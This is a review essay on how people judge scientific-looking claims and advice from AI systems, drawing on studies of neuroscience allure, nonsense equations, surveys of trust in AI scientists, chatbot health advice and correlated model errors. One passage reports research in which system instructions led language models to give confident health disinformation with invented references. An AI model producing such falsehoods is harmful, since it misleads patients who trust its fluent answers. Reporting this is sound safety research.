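Text can also look scientific without citing anyone. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from another person's point of view. A bad one just repeated that people misjudge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which did nothing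 to explain the finding. This addition made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts.

The effect has held up fairly well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the test of bad explanations five times. When they combined their results with the original, irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. People also tend to find longer explanations more satisfying, but Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length did not account for the effect.

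Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that neuroscience had an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations on people's judgements. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true average may be smaller. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. Neuroscience had a larger effect on how satisfying people found an explanation than on how convincing they found it or on mock jurors' verdicts.

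Expertise seems to offer some protection. In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise (*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, 2024). They had also tested one of the original explanations on 887 biology and biochemistry students over several years. These students rated the good version lower with the neuroscience added (0.28 compared with 0.83, on a scale from −2 to 2), and their ratings of the bad version barely changed.

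Pictures of brains, however, seem to add little persuasive power. A 2008 study by David McCabe and Alan Castel found that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image appeared beside it. Michael and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times, with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated the effect at only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, which is hard to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the neuroscience in the article's text may already have swayed readers. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little evidence that brain images are especially persuasive.

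Mathematics can impress people who cannot follow it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two real research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. He randomly chose one abstract and added an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there.

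| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Experience of reading research did not help, since people who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. But this was a single experiment with small groups, and it does not show that mathematical training protected the scientists.

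These results suggest a weakness in how people come to admire science. Pfänder and colleagues argued that people think scientists are competent because scientists discover things most people would have no idea how to find out. A meaningless equation can give the same impression of competence, because readers have no idea how anyone worked it out.

### A memory pill with a clinical trial

Companies can use real research to make an unproven treatment look effective. Prevagen is an American dietary supplement containing a protein first found in jellyfish. Its maker, Quincy Bioscience, advertised that a clinical trial had shown it improved memory. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general sued the company. They said that the trial, with 218 participants, had found no significant advantage over a placebo on any of its nine tasks, and that the researchers had then carried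 out more than 30 further analyses of smaller groups. If a treatment does nothing and researchers run 30 independent tests, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The company's advertisements relied on favourable results from these later analyses. In 2024, a federal court ordered the company to stop claiming that Prevagen improves memory. A customer who distrusted science might have ignored the trial. To avoid being misled, a customer who trusted science would have needed to know how the researchers found the reported benefit.

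Other sellers use scientific terms without any trial to support their claims. Skeptic's *The Rise of Decorative Neuroscience* cites advice that promises to change your brain. The promise is true but empty, because remembering a sentence also changes your brain.

### False text from language models

Writing a false article with technical vocabulary and plausible references used to take some skill. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Natansh Modi and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily AI can do it. The researchers instructed five language models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. Of the 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation, and some cited invented references. Four of the models gave false answers every time. Newer models have replaced all five, so these figures may not describe current safeguards. The researchers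 did not test whether people believed the answers.

Other research suggests that many readers would struggle to spot such errors. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 non-experts to evaluate answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and the rest by a language model. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart. They rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate as about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. The study used replies to patients rather than imitation research papers, so it is only indirect evidence about fake science.

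Researchers do somewhat better with scientific abstracts. In a 2023 study by Catherine Gao and colleagues, reviewers identified 68% of the abstracts written by an early version of ChatGPT, but also mistook 14% of genuine abstracts for AI text. The reviewers knew that some abstracts were fake, which ordinary readers usually don't know, and language models now write much better.

### How much people trust and what they trust

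Someone's level of trust is how readily they believe scientific claims in general. For that trust to be calibrated, they must also believe reliable claims more readily than unreliable ones. Suppose three readers each see 100 claims that look scientific. The table shows how many mistakes each would make by rejecting true claims or believing false ones.

| Reader | True claims believed | False claims believed | Mistakes if 90 claims are true | Mistakes if 20 claims are true |
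|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 90% | 18 | 74 |
| Sceptical | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Calibrated | 90% | 30% | 12 | 26 |

General scepticism helps a reader who mostly sees advertisements for miracle cures but harms one who mostly reads advice from a competent health agency. The calibrated reader does best in both cases. These sums give every mistake the same weight, although rejecting a good vaccine may do more harm than buying a useless supplement.

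A remedy for pseudoscience should therefore reduce belief in false claims without reducing belief in true ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested only the first part. In their fourth experiment, they asked people to list three examples of one of the following:

- people needing to think for themselves and not blindly trust the media or other sources;
- science saving lives or benefiting humanity;
- unusual or interesting landscapes, as a control.

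Everyone then read a version of the story about modified food. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, belief averaged 3.23 after the prompt to think critically, 3.40 after the prompt about the benefits of science and 3.54 after the control. The critical prompt lowered belief by about 0.28 standard deviations compared with the control. Belief was also lower after the critical prompt than after the prompt about science, but this difference was significant only when the researchers included people who had failed the check.

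Asking people to list three benefits of science did not raise belief, even in the version that cited scientists. This weakens the claim that trust itself makes people easier to mislead, although the task may not have changed how much anyone trusted science.

Critics of general scepticism can reply that the critical prompt might also have made people doubt a true story. Vaccine opponents tell people to think for themselves too, and a parent who followed that advice could end up doubting the health agency as well as the online physician. People already tend to err slightly towards doubting true news rather than believing false news. However, in a 2020 study by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

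### Checking a claim without doubting everything

Knowing about scientific methods might help people doubt false claims. In the first three experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of this knowledge (for example, identifying the best evidence that an exercise device builds strength) believed the false stories less. But in the experiment on modified food, citing scientists swayed higher scorers more, though only when the story described the retracted animal study in detail. These readers had probably learned to look for a peer-reviewed experiment, and the story included one without mentioning the retraction. The other experiments did not show this pattern, so it may be a fluke.

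**Looking up the source** would have exposed the retraction, and it can also expose references invented by AI systems. It works less well when the study exists and nobody has retracted it, as with the Prevagen trial. Sobkowicz also points to the spread of paper mills, businesses that write and sell bogus research articles. A careless search can also mislead people. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned low-quality sites.

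**Relying on scientific consensus** is probably the best of these remedies for someone who cannot judge a study, because broad agreement is much harder to fake than one article. A parent who checks what health agencies around the world recommend can discount the physician's single study without becoming suspicious of science as a whole. But new questions often have no consensus yet.

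## Do people judge and follow AI as they do scientists?

People judge advice from an AI system by much the same signs as advice from a human expert, but find it somewhat less credible. They think far worse of the companies that make AI, yet most people use AI. Americans have also begun to divide by party over AI, though less than over scientists.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

The Annenberg Center's researchers asked Americans to rate AI scientists on the same five factors they had used for scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of representative samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 people. The table shows some of the average ratings, from 1 to 5, where higher is always more favourable.

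| Rating | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

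AI scientists scored worst overall in both 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to a belief that AI research has unintended consequences, which received the lowest rating of all. But people also worry about the unintended consequences of other science, and AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on this measure, the same as on shared values and less than on trustworthiness (0.59). The gap on competence was only 0.26 points.

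People who distrust scientists tend to doubt their motives more than their skill, especially when the scientists work on AI. Scientists in general scored 0.35 points lower on trustworthiness than on competence, while for AI scientists the gap was 0.68 points. Yet people thought AI scientists were nearly as good as others at catching mistakes and preventing fraud, so they seem less worried about cheating than about whose interests the research serves. Many people could not name an AI scientist, so some may have been rating a company or its chief executive.

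People are often suspicious of new technologies at first, but less so as they get used to them. Walter and colleagues found no significant improvement between February 2024 and February 2025, although more Americans were using AI. But one year is a short time for suspicion to fade.

People's support for federal funding of AI research depended more on whether they expected to benefit from it (β = 0.31) than on how credible they found AI scientists (β = 0.16). For climate research, credibility (β = 0.33) mattered more than expected benefit (β = 0.16). This suggests that usefulness may matter more for AI than for climate research, although supporting research funding is different from trusting an AI's answers.

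### A party gap over AI

In February 2025, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and, in 2023, 1.32 points for climate scientists. Political ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general. Dror Walter says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

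By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, even though they trust scientists more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view in a September poll of 2,140 adults. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

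Percentages from questions with different cut-offs are hard to compare. One solution is to assume that opinions follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both parties. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each percentage into standard deviations from the middle, and the party gap is then

AI is developing too fast: Φ⁻¹(0.76) − Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.71 − 0.10 ≈ 0.6

confidence in scientists, October 2025: Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.65) ≈ 1.28 − 0.39 ≈ 0.9

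On this measure, the gap over the pace of AI is about two-thirds as large as the gap over scientists. But the two questions measure different things, since someone can think AI scientists are honest but moving too fast. Finding out whether ratings of AI scientists themselves have split by party would take a new survey using the five factors.

The partisan gap over AI probably opened, or at least widened, during 2026. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports that 73% of Republicans were concerned about growing AI use in December 2025, compared with 70% of all Americans.

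Party leaders took clearer positions in the months that followed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even some leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. In late October, Democrats launched a $4 million advertising campaign on AI against Republicans in key House races, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats using anxiety about AI to rally support for the next presidential election.

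These events resemble how elite cues divided opinion on climate change, but the timing does not fully fit. The September polls found a gap before the October advertising campaign, so the campaign cannot have caused it. Democratic politicians may have been following their voters. Trump's support for rapid development could have come first, reassuring Republicans and alarming Democrats, but the polls cannot show this.

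Political cues about AI are also mixed. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) describes a split within Trump's party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the politics of AI into six factions, including a "Tech Right" and "MAGA Populists". Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, and Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to keep AI under human control.

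Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it. In the poll Labow describes, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. If cues from leaders shape opinion, this confusion may help explain why the gap over AI is smaller than the gap over scientists.

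### The chatbot and the company behind it

People who say they trust or distrust AI may mean the system itself, the company that built it or the hospital that uses it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers use "trust" for all of these. A patient might accept an AI diagnosis mainly because they trust the health system. The United States was the subject of 28% of the studies, and only about 10% compared several countries, so the findings may not apply everywhere.

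Competence is fairly easy to judge in software, because it means working well and reliably. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) points out that benevolence and integrity fit less well, because software has no intentions of its own. People will still rate a chatbot on something close to integrity. In an experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), people rated ChatGPT at an average of 4.88 out of 7 for competence and 4.81 for what the researchers called benevolence. The benevolence score combined ratings of whether ChatGPT was trustworthy, unbiased, likely to tell the whole story and likely to separate fact from fiction. This is closer to honesty, since none of the ratings covered whether ChatGPT cares about the patient.

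Converting these ratings and those of AI scientists to a scale from 0 to 100 makes them roughly comparable:

AI scientists: competence (3.65 − 1)/4 ≈ 66%, trustworthiness (2.97 − 1)/4 ≈ 49%

ChatGPT: competence (4.88 − 1)/6 ≈ 65%, honesty (4.81 − 1)/6 ≈ 64%

People seem to think AI scientists are about as competent as ChatGPT but much less trustworthy. The ratings come from different surveys with different questions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but opinion polls show a similar contrast between AI companies and AI itself. In July 2026, Navigator Research found that 23% of people in competitive congressional districts had a favourable view of AI companies, while 65% had an unfavourable one. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans had a favourable view of AI itself in October.

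A low opinion of the maker therefore does not seem to carry over fully to the product. In the experiments on industry funding, by contrast, naming Kellogg's as a partner made people expect less fair research. Perhaps people can easily imagine a food company hiding a bad result, but find it harder to see how an AI company would profit from a wrong answer about a fever. Users may also rely on their own experience with the chatbot, whereas few people have any experience with a food company's laboratory.

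### The same advice from a nurse and a chatbot

Researchers can test whether people follow AI less readily than a human expert by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. Landrum and colleagues did this in July 2025 with 1,502 American adults, who read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice. A random third read that the advice came from Nurse Dobson, a registered nurse answering through an online patient portal. Another third read that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest read that it came from ChatGPT.

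The table shows the average ratings of the sources, and of their advice on lowering cholesterol and on chest discomfort.

| Source | Advice is credible (1–5) | Patient should follow it (1–4) | Source is competent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

Attributing the advice to an AI instead of a human nurse lowered participants' ratings of its credibility by 8–10% of the length of the scale, but lowered their willingness to see the patient follow it by only about 5%. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues had also found that people rated medical advice lower when they believed AI was involved, even if a physician was involved too.

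Whether people thought the patient should follow the advice depended more on what it said than on whether it came from an AI. Half the participants read advice that fitted common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The rest read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Surprising advice scored 0.28 points lower on whether the patient should follow it, nearly twice the drop for advice from an AI. The drop for surprising advice was larger for chest discomfort than for cholesterol, which is sensible because ignoring a heart attack is much worse than making an unnecessary trip to hospital.

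The loss from surprising advice was about the same for all three sources. This is the best evidence here that people judge AI and human experts the same way, by whether the advice fits what they already believe. Someone who is wrong about a vaccine may therefore resist a correction from either a chatbot or a nurse.

Participants found the specially trained AI nurse's advice no more credible than ChatGPT's. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already think ChatGPT is competent at everything, or may have been unsure what to make of the AI nurse, an unfamiliar product. Either way, a description of an AI system's training does not yet seem to give it the credibility that a medical licence gives a clinician.

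Politics also made little difference. In a third conversation, about egg freezing, some participants read advice that leaned conservative or liberal. They did not think the AI sources were less politically biased than the nurse, and their voting history did not reliably affect how credible they found the advice. But the study took place in July 2025, before the polls that found Democrats more worried about AI.

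The evidence that distrust of doctors drives people to chatbots is weak. In an exploratory analysis, Landrum and colleagues compared participants' ratings of two AI sources with their medical scepticism, measured by statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but scepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. They did not rate ChatGPT as more competent, although it was the only one of the two they could actually have used.

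### Reading an answer without asking for evidence

The nurse experiment isolates the effect of a name, but users also react to how a chatbot writes. In a study of medical answers by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, people could not tell an AI system's answers from doctors'. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* adds that participants preferred the AI answers overall and rated the accurate ones best. The study used GPT-3, an early system, so its results are dated, but current models write much better. Chatbot users know their advice comes from an AI, which may lower their trust, but they also see the quality of its writing, which may raise it.

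Earlier experiments measured deference more directly, by asking people for a numerical estimate before and after they received advice. The weight they gave the advice is

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give advice is how far they move toward it from their first guess, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 140, the weight is 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. In an experiment that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people guessed how heavy someone was from a photograph. They gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The other people were not experts, so this does not contradict the results for the human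 nurse.

Chatbots make deference harder to measure. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), users can accept only part of a chatbot's answer, whereas many older experiments only let participants accept or reject advice. A parent might accept a chatbot's list of side effects but ignore its recommendation to get the booster.

Few people seem to question a chatbot before believing it. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) found that many people judging scientific information from generative AI assumed the AI was correct simply because it was a machine, which researchers call the machine heuristic. All the participants talked with the chatbot, but Technion's *Who says that’s true?* reports that almost none asked for evidence or asked why it had chosen its sources.

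The study had only 30 participants, so it cannot show how common the habit is. But it suggests that people make little use of the chance to raise objections, which a leaflet does not offer.

People may rely too much on AI partly because they don't know how it works. *When ignorance induces reliance* (2026) examines how people's knowledge about generative AI affects its influence on their health decisions. A parent who knows that chatbots can invent references, for example, has a reason to check them. But teaching people how science works is only weakly linked to trust in scientists, so teaching them about AI may not have a large effect either.

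### Answers that express doubt

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested whether people rely less on an AI system when it expresses doubt. They asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When an answer began with words like "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

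The loss of confidence resembles what happens when scientists express vague doubts. The gain in accuracy matters more, because it shows that lower trust can be an improvement. Most of the experiments on scientists measured only whether trust rose or fell, not whether people's judgements got better.

Doubt helps most when it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose that a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, and expresses doubt in 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. The chance that an answer is right is then

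with doubt: 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

without doubt: 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 89%

A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes appears with every answer, so it leaves the chance at 80% each time. It may remind users to be careful, but they cannot use it to tell which answers need more care.

In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues published related experiments using language models that newer ones have since replaced. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

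Calibrated trust therefore depends partly on whether a system's wording matches its reliability. The same is true of scientists, but a scientist who sounds too certain can seem arrogant and lose trust. Neither of these experiments shows whether people similarly lose trust in a chatbot once they discover it was overconfident.

### Distrusted but widely used

Americans often say they are wary of AI. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half are more concerned than excited about it, and TechSpot's *Pew survey* puts the figure at 52%. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet OpenAI has said that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about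 health and wellness every week.

These could be different people, with the worried avoiding AI and the enthusiasts using it. But in Navigator Research's December 2025 survey, 70% of Americans were concerned about growing AI use, 77% used AI and 54% were comfortable using it. Even if the groups overlapped as little as possible, the shares would be

concerned, but using AI: 70% + 77% − 100% = 47%

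concerned, but comfortable using AI: 70% + 54% − 100% = 24%

So nearly half of Americans, at a minimum, were both concerned about AI and using it. Using AI does not mean deferring to it, since someone can ask a chatbot to shorten an email without believing anything it claims.

People are also selective about what they use AI for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% asked chatbots for this information. Labow reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue, but the figure for using it to decide how to vote was only 10%.

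Differences in what surveys ask probably explain most of the apparent contradiction. A person who worries about jobs or dislikes AI executives can still believe what a chatbot says about a fever. When Landrum and colleagues asked about specific advice, people rated it as moderately credible and rated both AI sources above the midpoint for competence. Yam and colleagues found that Americans are open to AI doing many healthcare tasks if a human reviews its work. A person can ask a chatbot first and still want a doctor to make the final decision.

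**Convenience** gives people a reason to use a source they do not fully trust, especially when the alternative is expensive. An uninsured woman in one of Navigator Research's focus groups said, "AI will tell me if I should see a doctor or not." Many users may follow a chatbot without trusting it because they have no alternative. Convenience could also change habits. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* describes "learned dependency", in which people who find AI useful gradually stop checking its answers.

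Fluent writing could make people defer more than they intend to. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in longer answers, even though those answers were no more accurate. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is unreliable and still find each answer convincing.

Private use is a weaker explanation for deference. Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers can find AI an immediate, patient and nonjudgmental alternative to their colleagues. This gives people a reason to ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a person. But it should also make a chatbot's answers easier to ignore than the advisers' recommendations in the disclosure experiments, because people can reject a chatbot's advice without insulting anyone.

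Trust in science sometimes shows the opposite pattern. Sobkowicz points out that people in wealthy democracies express fairly high trust in research, while some groups show their distrust by refusing to follow scientists' advice. General questions about trust can therefore overstate or understate people's willingness to follow advice. One parent may say they trust scientists and still refuse a booster, while another may say they distrust AI but book a booster appointment because a chatbot recommended it.

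## Where does trust in scientists fail as a model for trust in AI?

The comparison with scientists fails mainly because an AI has fewer rivals checking what it says. A parent who takes a health agency's advice about a booster also relies, usually without knowing it, on rival immunologists who would be glad to prove the agency wrong. A chatbot gets less of this checking. It also talks to the parent directly, changes every few months and may not be capable of honesty. Each of these differences makes some finding about scientists a weaker guide to trust in AI, though most of these objections can be partly answered.

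### When specialists become novices

Merton and Oreskes thought science deserves trust because experts criticise one another. This only works if the critics know about as much as the people they criticise. If an AI system surpassed every immunologist, immunologists could read its answer but would be unable to tell whether it was right. Marchal and colleagues warn that critical human review of AI systems could become obsolete in this way.

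Scientific consensus would also lose much of its value as a guide. If a thousand immunologists all got their opinion from the same AI system, their agreement would add nothing to its answer. A layperson could ask a rival system, but would then have to decide which one to trust if the two disagreed. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) describes this problem, which was raised by the philosopher Rico Hauswald and is almost the same as Goldman's problem of how a novice should choose between two experts. But Goldman's novice could at least look for other experts who were competent to rate the two.

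The best reply is that checking an answer often takes less knowledge than finding it, as with Goldman's eclipse. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, gives the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. People largely cannot understand its inner workings, but biologists can check a prediction by measuring the protein's shape in the laboratory.

This works less well when the truth takes decades to appear, as with a chemical that might cause cancer in old age. For knowledge beyond that of human experts, Marchal and colleagues suggest judging how the system reached its answer, including whether its reasoning is consistent and testable. Specialists could do this when they can follow the argument. Otherwise, they will probably ask another AI system to check it, which helps only if the two systems don't make the same mistakes.

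### Many models, few independent opinions

Copies of one model share its blind spots. Models from different companies may share many of them too, because the companies train them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

Suppose three models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and all three give the parent the same answer. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they make their mistakes:

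| Errors | All three right | All three wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Half shared | 80.8% | 5.0% | 94% |
| Fully shared | 90% | 10% | 90% |

In the middle row, 5% of questions mislead all three models at once, and each model makes its other mistakes independently. Asking three models instead of one raises the parent's confidence from 90% to only 94%. A hundred more models would hardly help, because the majority would still be wrong on the 5% of questions that mislead them all. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if something the voters have in common can make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right, majority voting has a minimum error rate, however many voters are added.

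Real models are far from the top row. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. More worryingly, models with higher accuracy had more errors in common, even across different companies and designs. If this continues, models will get worse at catching each other's mistakes as they become more accurate, which is when people will most need them to do it.

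Forecasting allows a rough comparison with humans. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. The formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

three models: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

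three people, at a correlation of 0.2: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 2.1

As the groups grow, the effective number of models approaches 1/0.77, or 1.3, and the effective number of people approaches 1/0.2, or 5. These models are now old, but newer ones also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models failed on the same 6 of 200 hard questions, far more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

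Taking a vote among models can even give a worse answer than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but someone who did not know Colombian law could not have told which model was right.

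All this makes what people have learned about agreement among scientists a less reliable guide to agreement among chatbots. In experiments by Pfänder and colleagues, people treated agreement between strangers as a sign of accuracy, which is sensible if the strangers don't copy each other. A parent who treats agreement between three chatbots the same way will end up too confident.

Whole scientific fields have been wrong together too, so the difference is one of degree, and developers may be able to reduce it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how much the writing of 38 models had in common, since two texts with similar patterns compress well together. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more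 shared mistakes than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086.

A parent can't run this test, and comparing models from different companies is a poor substitute. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models that judge other models' answers are about as correlated across companies as within one. But in *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were more correlated within a family (0.67) than between families (0.53). Even so, the 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

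### Can software have integrity?

A scientist who invents data can lose their job, reputation and future grants. These penalties give the public some reason to expect honesty, and perceived honesty matters a great deal to trust. Across the 45 scientific occupations rated, perceived morality predicted trust much better than perceived competence did. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that deceives people, but it is far from clear that this punishes the model. If software cannot be honest or dishonest, the strongest predictor of trust in scientists may not apply to it.

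Philosophers disagree about whether AI can be trusted or only relied on. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting something means predicting that it will do what you are counting on it to do. The affective account adds that you expect it to act out of goodwill towards you. The normative account adds instead that you expect it to do what it ought to do and can hold it responsible if it doesn't. Ryan argues that AI fits only the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance. He also thinks the phrase "trustworthy AI", which a European Commission expert group had adopted, draws attention away from the people who build and use these systems. He was writing about AI built for narrow tasks, before chatbots were common, but his argument does not depend on how well a system performs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise denies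 that accurate predictions could give an AI system genuine expertise.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, finds that scientists face the same difficulty when they use AI. Scientists accept work they can't check from colleagues who can be held responsible for it. They also use instruments they don't understand, as long as somebody else understands them and can answer for them. But many AI systems reach their results in ways nobody fully understands. Koskinen concludes that no one can answer for such a system in the usual way, so scientists who use it rely on it blindly.

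Peters argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that people can take responsibility for a system without seeing all of its workings, and that Koskinen overlooks how opaque people are. An experienced doctor often cannot say exactly what made a rash look dangerous, and patients trust the doctor anyway. Ortmann responds that relying on AlphaFold2 requires good evidence that it is reliable for the job and researchers who can be trusted to have tested it properly, but not trust in AlphaFold2 itself.

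Some philosophers keep the comparison with experts but use it to make weaker claims. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds on Hauswald's work and treats a source as an authority if it is in a much better position than the user to get at the truth. A source could meet this standard without having beliefs or intentions, and Lange thinks some AI systems already meet it in narrow fields. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison against recent criticism by Boisseau. They say it was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that the same system might be both an instrument and an expert. Bell proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses when this helps to answer a question, without claiming that they mean what they say.

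Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks what people need the concept for, such as distinguishing trust from reliance and making sense of distrust. He then compares how well different accounts of trust meet those needs, both those that require the trusted party to be an agent and those that don't. Which account is right may not matter much for predicting how people will behave, because they readily rate a chatbot on traits like honesty whether or not it can have them.

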